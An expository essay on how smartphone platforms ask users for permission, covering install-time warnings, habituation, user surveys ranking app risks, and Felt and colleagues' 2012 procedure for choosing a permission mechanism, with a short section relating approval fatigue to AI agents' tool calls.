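# Matching permission mechanisms to risk, from smartphones to AI agents

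## How phones ask for permission and why people stop reading

A platform uses permissions to control what an app can do. Each permission lets the app access one resource, such as the camera or contact list, or take one kind of action, such as sending text messages. Desktop programs traditionally inherited every privilege of the person running them, so a card game could open any file that person could. Smartphones, web browsers and newer desktop systems instead give each app few privileges at first and require it to obtain the rest through a permission system.

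Platforms usually leave at least part of the decision about which requests to grant to the user. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) gives two purposes for this: to tell people about possible risks, and to involve them in decisions about their own security and privacy. Android had a further reason at the time, since Google did not review or restrict the apps that developers offered. People also differ in what they want protected. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues interviewed a mother who worried about people learning her daughter's location through the phone they shared, and a man whose only concern was his battery.

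### One mechanism for everything

In 2012, Android and iOS asked for permission in very different ways. On Android, a developer listed the permissions an app wanted in a file packaged with it. When a user pressed "Download", the store showed this list under large category headings, with a smaller label for each specific permission and a fuller explanation if the user tapped. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. This is an install-time warning, and accepting it authorised the app's later use of everything on the list. Felt, Egelman and colleagues counted 124 permissions that Android presented in this way. iOS asked about two, location and notifications. It did so while the app was running, using a confirmation dialog, which is a box that interrupts the user with a choice to allow or deny an action.

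Google deliberately asked for permissions before installation. It argued in its security documentation that too many prompts lead people to say OK to any dialog, and a single list would spare them the repetition. But each platform used one mechanism for everything it asked about. On Android, the permission to stop the phone from sleeping appeared in the same kind of list as the permission to send text messages at the owner's expense.

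### Two ways of answering a prompt

A permission request is a closed question because the user can only grant or refuse it. To predict how people would handle such questions, the Berkeley group borrowed the dual path model from research on how people answer surveys. In this model, a person who is optimising reads and interprets the question, retrieves what she knows from long-term memory, and decides according to her disposition and beliefs. If she is satisficing, she does not fully understand the question, so she picks up whatever cue stands out and relies on a simple rule. For a permission list, that rule may just be "this is the page where I press the button".

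People rarely pick up a phone to make security decisions. They want to read their email or install a game, so when a dialog interrupts them, they have little reason to work out the best answer. After clicking through the same warning often enough, they also stop reading it, a loss of attention called habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) quotes an older definition from psychology, "decreased response to repeated stimulation". According to the paper, the first exposure leaves a mental model of the warning, and the brain automatically and unconsciously compares each later warning with that model and inhibits the response when the two match.

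### What Android users noticed and understood

In the autumn of 2011, Felt and colleagues ran two studies for *Android Permissions* to find out whether Google's list of permissions before installation avoided the problem. In their model, a warning works only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it, cares about it and then acts on it, and a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. The studies tested noticing, understanding and acting.

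For the first study, they advertised inside Android apps in the United States and Canada, offered a free music download, and obtained 308 valid responses to a questionnaire designed for a phone screen. For the second, they paid 25 Android owners around San Francisco $60 each for an interview in a coffee shop. Participants used their own phones. The interviewers introduced themselves as computer science students and hid their interest in security until the end, because people tend to overstate their caution when they know it is being studied.

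In the questionnaire, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions before their last download, and 71% said they had looked at some kind of review. Interview participants installed a coupon app while talking through what they were doing, and were then asked what had been on the page they had just passed. Of the 24 people whose answers counted (another was excluded for never having installed an app without help), 4 had looked at the permissions, or 17%. Another 10 had not looked but knew that the page listed them. The remaining 10, or 42%, were unaware of them. "I just accept and download it," one said. The match between the two figures of about 17% is reassuring, but the 95% confidence interval for 4 people out of 24 runs from 5% to 37%, so some of the closeness is luck.

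Some participants also showed signs of habituation. Three of the ten who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped. One woman had gradually lost her concern about the location permission because so many of her apps requested it. At the time, about 90% of Android apps triggered a warning. These are the recollections of a few people, and the study did not follow anyone over time.

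Only 3% of survey respondents (8 of 302) correctly answered all three of their questions about what Android permission warnings allowed an app to do. Each question showed a real warning and was drawn at random from a set of eleven. An answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every correct option and no wrong one. By that standard, 21% of all answers were correct, but 53% included at least one correct option, so respondents without a perfect score may still have understood some of what the warnings meant. Even the researchers made a mistake on one question. They wrote the camera question on the assumption that the permission did not cover stored photos, and later discovered that any Android app could view or edit the photo library without any permission.

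Many of the mistakes came from reading the large category heading and concluding that the permission allowed more than it did. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card (32%) as thought it let an app place calls (35%). In the interviews, participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, and on average they described 39% of them correctly. When asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. The question is hard because, to know that an app cannot do something, a user has to know that a separate permission for it exists, and Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions.

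In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at some time refused an app because of its permissions. When interviewers asked 25 people the same question and requested details, five could give them. Two of those five had scored very poorly on comprehension, so even refusals were not always informed.

Felt and colleagues still saw some value in the system, though its list of permissions did not work for most users. Five of their interviewees had paid attention to permissions at some point and could describe at least 70% of them correctly, and such people might protect others by writing reviews. Among other changes, the researchers recommended hiding permissions that carry no clear risk and surveying users to find out which those are.

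### Prompts at the moment of use

Install-time warnings appear before users know what an app will do with its permissions. Microsoft's experience with Windows suggests that asking later doesn't ensure that people read the request. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which shows a confirmation dialog when a program tries to make a system-level change. In a 2008 post titled *User Account Control*, Ben Fathi, the Microsoft vice president for core operating system development, reported that people saw a prompt in half of their sessions in Vista's first months, and in a third after an update. Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts in the original release and 91% after the update. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the dialog, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi wrote that Microsoft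 was concerned that users were responding out of habit.

Better wording helps with part of this. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain why the dialog had appeared. But this usability test measured comprehension and didn't show what happens after months of prompts.

A high approval rate does not prove habit either, because many prompts follow something the user has just told the computer to do, and approving those is correct. Prompts that users should refuse are a better test. Sara Motiee studied how people use these Windows controls in her University of British Columbia thesis, *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*. In a 2010 study, she and two colleagues showed participants illegitimate prompts while they were busy with other tasks, and most approved them. The slides for *How to Ask for Permission*, a talk by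 Felt, Egelman and colleagues, put the share who consented to the fake dialogs at 95%.

Vance and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition in a three-week field experiment. Most earlier studies, they point out, inferred habituation from a single session, often with far more warnings than people see in ordinary life. They built an Android app store, told students that it had no connection with the research, and had them install and rank three apps every weekday. The students were to reject any app that requested one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting photos or selling browsing data, and had to pass a quiz on those four before they began. The 102 participants in the analysis saw just under five warnings a day. Those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Because they had passed the quiz, ignorance of which permissions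 to reject cannot explain the drop.

A second group saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, and its rate still fell from 87% to 76%. Both groups had the same tedious task and the same rewards, so the 21-point difference between them is good evidence that the warnings' unchanging appearance caused much of the first group's decline. A five-day companion experiment with brain scans and eye tracking found that attention partly recovered from one day to the next, but not enough to make up for the overall loss.

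### Attention as a shared supply

Habituation also spreads from one warning to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The users seemed to have learned to accept such dialogs blindly from the licence agreements that come with most software, and they carried the habit over to a dialog about something else. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argued in economic terms that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt weakens every other warning that needs the same attention. A developer who adds a dialog gets the benefit of having asked, but the lost attention affects the rest of the system.

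If that is right, a trivial prompt does harm even when the user answers it correctly, because it leaves less attention for a serious one. The Berkeley group concluded that a platform should use up users' attention only on permissions with severe consequences. They proposed choosing a mechanism for each permission, ranging from granting it without asking to showing a warning at installation, and they surveyed smartphone users to learn which risks people regard as minor.

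### From apps to agents

The same difficulty has returned with AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that combines a large language model with other software so that it can call and run external tools. A tool call is one request to such a tool, for instance to read an email, transfer money or delete a file. An approval class is a group of agent actions that share one rule for when a person must approve them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), for example, all actions that spend money form one category, whatever tool carries them out, and the user sets the whole category to "allow", "ask" or "never".

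*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's tools and skills need permissions similar to those of mobile apps. Such permissions would bring the same problems they have on phones. Michael and Roesner warn that users overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much, while granting permissions automatically leaves them with less transparency and control. A review cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) finds that users of current agents are caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. One solution would be to match the amount of friction to the harm an action could do, so that an agent could look up a train time without asking but would have to stop and ask before emptying a bank account. This leaves open whether a platform can sort actions that way, and whether people would make better decisions if it did.

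## Ranking smartphone risks by how upset users would be

A platform that wants to reserve its prompts for serious risks has to know which risks its users take seriously. In 2012, the major smartphone platforms all warned about different app actions. In *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012) wrote that they knew of no platform that had based its choice on user research. Earlier studies of mobile privacy couldn't guide the choice because they covered only location sharing.

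### Ninety-nine things an app might do

The three researchers surveyed 3,115 smartphone users about 99 risks, all things an app might do without permission. Participants rated how upset they would be if a given risk occurred, from 1 ("indifferent") to 5 ("very upset"). The risks belonged to 54 privileges, the resources and actions that a phone can make available to apps.

The score for each risk was its "very upset rate", the percentage of respondents who chose 5. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2016) later used the same measure in *Information Disclosure Concerns in The Age of Wearable Computing* and explained why they preferred it to an average. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be accurate. Most people also mind at least a little when a device acts without asking, so it is more useful to compare risks by how many people chose the highest rating.

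The very upset rate ignores differences among ratings below 5. Suppose 20% of people choose 5 for each of two risks, but the other 80% choose 4 for one and 1 for the other. Both risks have a very upset rate of 20%, although nearly everyone minds the first and most people are indifferent to the second. This difference matters to a platform looking for harmless permissions, which needs to know how many people barely care.

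Felt, Egelman and Wagner also asked 41 smartphone users to discuss the risks in their own words. The users found the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying, but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked ones.

Two years later, some of the same researchers retested five of the risks, which had been among the least and most concerning in 2012. In *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices*, Lee, Egelman and colleagues (2015) asked a new sample of 1,782 people about two of the five risks each. Only 6% said they would be very upset if an app vibrated their phone, and 20% if it connected to a Bluetooth device such as a headset. More said so about an app taking screenshots of other apps (56%), unmuting a phone call (58%), or making calls or sending texts that cost money (92%).

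*Privacy Leakage in Mobile Computing* (2014), a literature review, summarises what appears to be the 2012 survey and describes location sharing, the subject of all the earlier research, as a mid-level risk. Users worried more about their contacts, text messages, emails and photos, and they ranked risks higher when third parties were involved.

### Why the survey rated risks and not permissions

The 54 privileges carried 99 risks, an average of nearly two each. For example, Mylonas, Theoharidou and Gritzalis (2013) point out in *Assessing privacy risks in Android* that Android's permission to send text messages covered both ordinary and premium numbers. An app could use it to send a message at the usual rate or to run up a large bill, and a single rating for "sending text messages" would not distinguish between the two.

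A risk such as "An app sent text messages that cost you money" is also easier to rate than a permission, because anyone can picture the event. The Berkeley group's own questionnaire had found that few Android users could say what a permission allowed, so ratings of permission names would partly measure confusion.

Platforms grant permissions, so the risk ratings still have to be turned into a decision about each permission. The cautious choice is to judge a permission by its worst risk, because an app that obtains the permission can do everything it allows. Some harms also require more than one permission. Mylonas and colleagues note that an app that has read someone's data needs a channel to pass it on, such as the internet, text messages or Bluetooth, and Android protected each channel with its own permission.

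### The same question about wearable devices

The wearables study applied the method to data that head-worn cameras, smartwatches and fitness trackers might collect. In August 2014, Lee and colleagues recruited 2,250 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They removed 366 people who failed either of two comprehension questions and 102 who gave incomplete answers or were under 18, leaving 1,782.

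Participants read about an invented device, the "Cubetastic3000", so that press stories about Google Glass would not influence their answers. They then rated how upset they would be if an app on it obtained information about them and shared it without asking first. The researchers combined 72 kinds of data with four recipients (friends, work contacts, the public, and the app's own server with no further sharing) to make 288 scenarios, and each participant saw six, chosen at random.

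Selected results, as the percentage of people who would be very upset:

| Data | All recipients | Friends | Public | Work contacts | App's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of you unclothed | 96 | 97 | 94 | 100 | 90 |
| Bank account information | 96 | 94 | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| Credit card information | 89 | 100 | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| Audio of work conversations | 87 | 94 | 96 | 100 | 53 |
| Medical conditions | 78 | 92 | 85 | 85 | 40 |
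| Location, to within metres | 61 | 57 | 92 | 63 | 25 |
| Sleeping patterns | 41 | 43 | 41 | 62 | 21 |
| Gender | 15 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 9 |

This ranking is clear only at the extremes. At least 141 people rated each kind of data, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. Every item from 26th place to 42nd scored between 65% and 73%, so their order could easily change with another sample. Some combinations of data and recipient had only 35 ratings, so their margin of error can reach 17 points.

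Even so, the recipient made a large difference. Averaged over all the data, 75% of answers were "very upset" when the recipient was a work contact, 72% for the public and 69% for friends, but only 42% for the app's server. Lee and colleagues suggest that the server figure is lower because sharing with a server has fewer social consequences, and because some facts that would be odd for a friend to know, such as when you sleep, are normal for a fitness tracker to record.

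They nevertheless call the effect of the recipient small, citing a phi coefficient of 0.11 for the widest gap. That number is the chi-square statistic divided by the number of answers. Phi is normally the square root of this, 0.33, which is a medium effect by the usual convention. Their other conclusion, that the kind of data matters more than the recipient, does not depend on the coefficient, because it comes from statistical models in which the kind of data better predicted a "very upset" answer.

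How upset users would be depends partly on who receives their data, which is difficult for permissions to address. A platform can control whether an app reads the user's location but has much less control over where the app sends it. The same permission could lead to an outcome that would greatly upset 25% of people or to one that would greatly upset 92%.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether broader classes could replace the 72 items. Two researchers sorted the items into six types of data and five types of harm. Financial harm scored highest, at 82%, and medical disclosure lowest, at 47%. A model built on these classes, together with the recipient and the person's attitude to privacy, fitted the answers almost as well as one that used every item separately. A platform might therefore estimate concern about a new sensor without a new survey. But such estimates could be unreliable, because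 the medical class grouped serious health information with age, gender and mood.

### Severity without likelihood

Asking users how upset they would be if a harm occurred measures its severity but not its probability, and both affect whether a prompt is worth showing. If a harm is severe but almost no app causes it, users will be right to approve nearly every prompt about it, and those prompts will add to habituation.

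Felt, Egelman and Wagner also asked the same 3,115 people about their experiences with "misbehaving" apps, to estimate how often each risk occurs relative to the others. These reports probably undercount misbehavior that is hard to see. People notice when a phone buzzes for no reason, but an app can copy their contacts without any visible sign.

Mylonas and colleagues estimated the likelihood of privacy threats from app data instead of people's memories. They collected 27,673 apps from Google's store in 2013 and counted how often apps in each category requested the combinations of permissions that a given threat requires. They then scored three things from 1 to 4: how easily the data identifies a person, how severe the user says the disclosure would be, and how common the permission combination is in the app categories the user favours. They converted the sum of the first two scores to an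 impact level from 1 to 4, then added the third score to determine the risk level.

One of their two invented users is a businessman who says he might lose his job if someone read the files on his phone. Identification scores 4 and severity 3, and their sum of 7 puts the impact at its maximum of 4. Between 10% and 40% of the apps in his usual categories request the necessary permissions, so likelihood scores 2. Adding impact and likelihood gives 6, which is in the second-highest risk band. The arithmetic is crude, and a request for permissions shows only that an app could misuse data. The researchers say so too, noting that such a request doesn't make an app malicious. Still, their method keeps severity and likelihood separate until the final step, and they suggest the 2012 ranking as a source for severity.

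### Disagreement about minor risks

The same paper argues against any single ranking because people value the same loss differently. The businessman would be irritated if his browsing history reached his friends, while the other invented user, a teenager, would be humiliated. These examples are not evidence, but in the wearables survey, people who scored higher on a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns also gave higher ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.45.

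Participants agreed most about the worst risks and least about the mildest. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.31 for the unclothed video and about 1.4 for heart rate and gender. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since ratings can't spread out when almost everyone chooses the maximum. But no kind of data was harmless to everyone, and even for gender, the lowest-ranked item, 15% of answers were "very upset". Permissions with low-ranked risks are the obvious ones to grant without a prompt, but a platform that follows the majority will also misjudge the most people on these. The survey did not find two opposed camps on any item, so the majority view is not an average of extremes.

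### What the wording and the scale can distort

All the questions describe an app acting without asking first, so some of the upset is about the lack of consent, whatever the app does. In the wearables study, 60% of all ratings were at the maximum. Because this wording is in every question, it should distort the order of the risks less than the absolute ratings, and Lee and colleagues accept that the scores support only comparisons between scenarios. The questions also leave out benefits. A person may hate the idea of an app sharing her location and still want a map that shows her friends where she is.

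The device named in the question may also affect people's answers. When the 2015 paper asked about the five phone risks on the invented wearable, the share of people who would be very upset rose from 58% to 87% for an unmuted call and from 20% to 44% for the Bluetooth connection. But only about 30 people answered each wearable version, and the final paper dropped the comparison as misguided.

How strongly people feel about an outcome also does little to predict what they will do at a prompt. In *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020), an experiment with 60 people, 79.6% said they had at some time refused to install an app because of its permissions. During the experiment this happened once, and participants checked the permissions before only 7% of installations. This is an objection to using the ratings to predict behaviour, but a weaker one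 to using them to decide what deserves a prompt, since someone who skips the permission list may still be furious if an app runs up their phone bill.

### Consequences that people cannot see

A more serious problem for the method is that a low rating can mean either that a risk is minor or that users don't know what it leads to. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* (Mehrnezhad, Toreini and colleagues, 2016) showed that a script on a web page could read a phone's motion and orientation sensors without any permission and work out the PIN the user was typing. When the PIN came from a set of fifty, the script's first guess was right 74% of the time. Yet users worried less about these sensors than about better-known ones such as the camera and microphone.

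Biometric data was the least worrying of the six types of data that Lee and colleagues studied, at 46%. This surprised them, and they thought most people probably had an inaccurate idea of what a thief could do with it. *Catering to Your Concerns* (2018) collected the actual permission settings of 36 phone users and found little concern about the calendar, reminder and Bluetooth permissions. The paper attributes this to most people failing to consider the risks. But people who had considered the risks and found them trivial could equally have chosen the same settings, and researchers can't tell which happened from settings or ratings. The same problem arises with AI agents. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), most of the 16 participants had not expected what an "Always Allow" choice could lead to, but after they read about it, their median concern was at the top of the scale.

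Careful wording can solve part of this problem. In the wearables survey, 93% of answers about a video of the participant entering a PIN at a cash machine were "very upset". People clearly care about losing a PIN, but they don't know that a motion sensor can reveal one. If experts first work out what access to a resource makes possible, and users then rate that outcome, the rating no longer depends on users' technical knowledge. But this works only for attacks the experts have thought of, so ratings are most trustworthy for something like vibration, where describing the event describes all of the harm.

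The alternative to asking users was to rely on the platforms' own judgement, which had produced very coarse distinctions. In 2013, Android granted "normal" permissions automatically and required users to approve "dangerous" ones before installation. Mylonas and colleagues criticise an earlier attempt to score Android's risks for treating these labels as a guide to harm, since users care far more about some "dangerous" permissions than others. For example, Bluetooth and text messaging were both "dangerous", but 20% of people would be very upset by an unwanted Bluetooth connection, compared with 92% for premium calls and texts. A survey can detect a gap that large despite its faults. Felt and colleagues needed little more precision than that in *How to Ask for Permission*, because they used the ratings to identify permissions whose abuse would merely annoy users.

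## The 2012 procedure for choosing a mechanism

Felt and colleagues wanted platforms to choose a mechanism separately for each permission, and *How to Ask for Permission* gives a procedure for doing so. In the slides for their 2012 talk, they called it the "wrong question" to ask whether permission requests were better before installation, as on Android, or while an app was running, as on iOS. The procedure is mainly for people designing a new platform where nobody reviews apps before users can install them.

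The procedure rests on two principles. A platform should conserve its users' attention and use it only for permissions with severe consequences. It should also avoid, where possible, interrupting people's main task with an explicit security decision. The first principle limits how many permissions a platform asks about, and the second affects how it asks. Picking a photo from a list also takes some attention, but someone who wants to send a photo has to pick one anyway.

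### Four mechanisms in order of preference

Felt and colleagues rank the ways of granting a permission by how much attention they take from the user. Automatic grants take the least, followed by trusted UI, confirmation dialogs and install-time warnings. A platform should use a mechanism only when those that take less attention won't work.

With an automatic grant, the developer still has to declare the permission, but the platform grants it without involving the user. Automatic grants suit actions that are easy to reverse, such as changing the phone's volume, and actions that are merely annoying, such as vibration. Felt and colleagues compare this to the web, where at the time any site could play audio or open a pop-up alert without permission. People who disliked this left the site, and the web remained usable.

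An annoying app can be hard to identify and leave, because the phone may be running several when it starts to buzz. Felt and colleagues therefore recommend combining automatic grants with auditing, which can mean showing the user which app caused a change (attribution) or offering a way to undo it. In one of their mock-ups, the wallpaper settings show which app last changed the picture and let the user change it back. In another, the clock settings show which app last set the time. Once users know which app is responsible, they can uninstall it.

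This arrangement could fail if many apps abused the same permission. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that automatic granting may be wrong for permissions that many developers have a motive to abuse. They expect auditing to deter developers on platforms with a central app store, because users who know which app misbehaved can give it a bad review.

Auditing depends on people noticing the misbehaviour and blaming the right app. Thompson, Johnson and colleagues tested both steps in a laboratory with 76 Android users in *When it's better to ask forgiveness than get permission* (2013). They gave participants phones, asked them to review some timer apps, and secretly made the phones vibrate. Afterwards they explained what had happened, repeated the vibration and asked which app was responsible. Of the participants whose phones showed a notification about the vibration, 81% named the right app,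 compared with 31% of those using ordinary Android. In a second task, the wallpaper changed to a picture of Justin Bieber while participants were reviewing drawing apps. Labelling the wallpaper with the name of the app that had set it raised correct answers from 8% to 34%.

Before the researchers explained anything, only 49% of participants had noticed the vibration and only 18% had noticed the new wallpaper. So even with the label, most people would not have identified the app that changed their wallpaper. Thompson and colleagues considered this good enough to deter abuse, since a few knowledgeable users can warn everyone else through reviews. That may be true of popular apps, but the experiment did not test it. An undo option requires less of users, who can restore the old wallpaper without knowing which app replaced it.

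### Buttons and screens that the platform draws

Trusted UI is part of the app's normal workflow, but only the platform controls it, so an app cannot alter it to trick the user. Felt and colleagues describe three forms:

- A chooser shows the user's photos, contacts or files, and the app receives only the items the user selects. Web browsers and Windows 8 already handled files this way.
- A review screen shows a change that the app proposes, such as a new calendar event, and lets the user edit or reject it. iOS did this for text messages. The app wrote the message and filled in the recipient, and iOS showed an editable preview and sent nothing until the user pressed send.
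- An embedded button sits inside the app's own screen. The app leaves a space, and the platform draws a button there, for instance to send a text message or take a photo.

These controls don't interrupt people because using them is part of what people are already doing, which also gives them a reason to look at what they are pressing. The main weakness of trusted UI is that it works only when there is a user action to attach it to. A security app that responds to malware, for example, does so without the user pressing anything. Trusted UI also takes effort to design, because one button has to suit thousands of apps, and it limits how those apps can look. Felt and colleagues suggest letting developers choose a button's size, position or colours. Earlier researchers had proposed relying on trusted UI much more widely, but their proposals were little used because it could not cover a whole permission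 system.

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues described a working version of the embedded button, which they called an access control gadget and built into a research operating system. A separate program called a resource monitor guards each resource, and apps can reach the camera only through the camera's monitor. To get a photo, an app has the system place a camera gadget at a certain point on the app's screen. The app cannot change the gadget's pixels. The system activates the gadget only when it is fully visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. This stops an app from covering part of the label or slipping the button under a finger that is about to tap something else. Apps also cannot fake a tap, because the system accepts input only from physical devices. When the user presses the gadget, the monitor takes the photo and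 passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot take the picture later, when the phone is pointing at something else.

A malicious app could still mislead people about why they are pressing a button. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a tic-tac-toe game that uses location buttons as its circles. They worry less about counterfeit buttons, because a button that the platform did not draw cannot grant anything. If a button's security depended on users recognising it as genuine, trusted UI would have a serious problem, because people are poor at telling who drew what. Harbach and Johnson (2026) found that Chrome users correctly identified the source of a piece of interface in 53% of cases on mobile devices and 55% on computers.

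Android has recently added more controls of this kind. Android 17 has a contact picker, which Google's Android Developers site describes as a standardised interface for sharing contacts with an app, and a location button that apps can embed. According to Android Developers' *Redefining Location Privacy*, developers can change the button's colours, outline, size and shape and choose its label from a fixed list, but cannot remove or alter the location icon. On older versions of Android, tapping the button opens the ordinary location prompt.

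### Mechanisms of last resort

Confirmation dialogs work for almost any permission because the platform can reuse one standard box and change the text. But users become habituated to them, and the dialogs are useless when the user isn't there to answer.

Install-time warnings are easy to build and can cover every permission, including those an app will need when nobody is available to approve its actions. But Felt and colleagues put them last because they interrupt the installation, look nearly identical each time and resemble licence agreements. Some users also wrongly believe that an app must ask again before using a permission they accepted at installation, so they may accept the list without much thought.

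### The five questions

To choose a mechanism, a designer asks up to five questions about a permission and stops at the first answer that leads to one.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? | Automatic grant | Go to question 2 |
| 2. If an app abuses the permission, is the result just an annoyance? | Automatic grant | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Did the user initiate the request? | Trusted UI | Go to question 4 |
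| 4. Can the user alter the action? | Trusted UI | Go to question 5 |
| 5. Does the action need to work without the user's immediate approval? | Install-time warning | Confirmation dialog |

The designer answers question 2 using the ratings of how upset users would be. Felt and colleagues say a platform should determine severity by surveying its users, but they set no numerical cut-off between an annoyance and a serious harm. The designer answers the other four questions from knowledge of what apps do.

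Running some familiar phone actions through the questions shows how they work.

**Vibration.** Nobody can undo a vibration, so the answer to question 1 is no. But survey respondents placed vibration among the least upsetting risks, so question 2 leads to an automatic grant. The platform can add a notification that names the app.

If an app changes the wallpaper, the user can restore the old picture in a few taps. The answer to the first question, whether the change is easy to undo, is therefore "yes", and the designer doesn't need the later questions. This is only true if the platform has kept the old picture. If an app could overwrite the only copy of a family photo, the change would not be easy to undo. A designer can therefore sometimes change the answer from "no" to "yes" by building a better undo function.

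**Sharing photos.** Once an app has copied a photo to its own server, the user can't get it back, and people care about their photos enough that the loss is more than an annoyance. Usually, though, the user starts the process by pressing a button such as "add a picture", so the answer to question 3 is yes and the platform provides a chooser. If the app started the process instead, question 4 would lead to the same result, because the user can select some photos and leave out the rest. The chooser controls which photos the app receives but not what the app does with them afterwards. According to USENIX's (2012) summary of the discussion at its workshop, Felt described where data goes after leaving the phone as an unsolved problem.

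A text message can't be recalled once it is sent, and it may cost money, which was among the risks that upset people most. When the user writes a message in an app and presses send, the user has initiated the request, so the platform can draw the send button or show a review screen. But some apps send messages without a tap, such as an app that automatically texts anyone whose call the user misses. Felt and colleagues recommend trusted UI when a permission's use is "typically" user initiated, so the designer must decide how to handle the exceptions.

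**Wiping messages from a stolen phone.** Deleting someone's messages is severe and hard to reverse. The app acts because the phone has been stolen, so the owner can't press a button or edit the action. The answers to the first four questions are no. The fifth answer is yes because the app must work without immediate approval, so the owner has to authorise the deletion in advance through an install-time warning.

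This last result is awkward because erasing a person's messages is the most destructive of the five actions, yet it gets the mechanism that Felt and colleagues consider worst at getting attention. Severity matters only in question 2, which separates annoyances from everything else. After that, the choice depends on how people use the permission and whether they are present. Severe permissions can therefore get different mechanisms even if users find them equally upsetting, and the same dialog can be used for permissions of very different severity. Whether people are present matters because a dialog on a thief's screen would not protect anyone. A platform that saved install-time warnings for a handful of permissions would also show them much less often than Android did in 2012, so people might notice them more.

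The first question has a different weakness. A yes leads directly to an automatic grant, so the procedure doesn't account for how severe the effects of an easily reversed action might be. Suppose an app mutes the ringer and the owner misses an urgent call. The owner can turn the volume back up in a second, but the call has still been missed. Asking whether the user can undo the action is therefore too narrow if the action can do damage before anyone notices. The presentation by Thompson and colleagues summarises the rule as covering permissions that are low risk "and" reversible, whereas in the original procedure either property is enough. Requiring both would avoid this problem, but it would also exclude vibration, which is harmless but irreversible.

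Felt and colleagues warn against automatic grants for permissions that many developers would want to abuse, even when the flowchart recommends one. The five questions also don't cover the likelihood of abuse, so a designer who followed only the flowchart would miss this exception.

### What users expect when they press a button

Felt and colleagues prefer trusted UI to dialogs partly because of two online surveys by Roesner and colleagues. More than 40% of the 139 participants in the first survey believed that an app could read the clipboard, which holds whatever the user last copied, only when the user pasted something into that app. This was the most common answer, but apps could read the clipboard at any time. These users believed they already had the protection that a platform-drawn paste button would provide.

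The same survey tested whether the platform has to draw the whole button. An earlier research system had let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons, while the system displayed a trustworthy label next to the cursor. When Roesner and colleagues showed participants buttons whose text contradicted the cursor label, participants followed the button in 87% of those trials. Most participants (61%) reported not noticing the cursor text at all, and mentioning it in the instructions made no significant difference. This is good evidence against putting a small trustworthy label beside a button the app controls.

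For the second survey, 186 people looked at screenshots of real Android apps that used the phone's location, took photos or sent text messages. They said whether each app could use the resource before they pressed the relevant button, and whether it should be able to. On average across the three resources, most people thought that the app could not and should not. However, most realised that apps could obtain location without a button press. Most still thought that apps shouldn't do this, but participants were less concerned about location than about the camera or text messages.

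Participants also considered apps that act without a tap. When an app sent a text in response to a missed call, 62% wrongly believed that the permission allowed it to send messages only in that situation, and 74% thought the permission should work that way. Roesner and colleagues proposed a gadget for such cases that would let the user approve access for a particular time, place or other common trigger. The missed-call app could then have permission to send texts only in response to missed calls.

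These surveys show that people's expectations are closer to trusted UI than to Android's permanent grants. Felt and colleagues also argue that people read and think before choosing when they are motivated and get what they expect, but the surveys did not measure this. Participants looked at screenshots and answered questions about ordinary apps, so their answers can't show whether anyone would catch a wrong recipient on a review screen or refuse a suspicious request. The samples were also unrepresentative, because men made up about four-fifths of each.

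Roesner and colleagues also examined 100 popular Android apps to see how many could work with access tied to a button press. They found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, contacts and calendar, and 62% of these needed access only in direct response to a user action. After allowing for scheduled access and for home screens that merely display information from other apps, they concluded that five of the apps needed permanent access to work as intended.

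The count also shows that question 3, "Did the user initiate the request?", is easy to answer for some permissions but has no single answer for those that apps use both with and without a user action. All 14 uses of the microphone followed a user action, which agrees with the slides for *How to Ask for Permission*, where microphone recording goes to trusted UI. Of the 43 uses of location, 22 followed a user action. Others included scheduled updates in weather apps, and 11, such as advertising, had nothing to do with the app's main purpose.

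### Sorting 83 permissions

To find out how many permissions would still require an interruption, Felt and colleagues compiled a platform-neutral list from Android's permissions, the capabilities in Windows Phone 7, the iOS prompts and a set of interfaces Mozilla had designed for web apps. They divided permissions that were too broad and merged duplicates. For example, Android's permissions to start when the phone starts and to keep running became one permission to "run all the time". This left 83 permissions, which they went through one at a time.

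Felt and colleagues assigned 46 of the 83 permissions (55%) to automatic grants, 19 (23%) to trusted UI, 13 (16%) to confirmation dialogs and 5 (6%) to install-time warnings. A platform could therefore handle 78% of the permissions without interrupting anyone. The researchers concluded that it could not eliminate dialogs and install-time warnings entirely without disabling some app functions.

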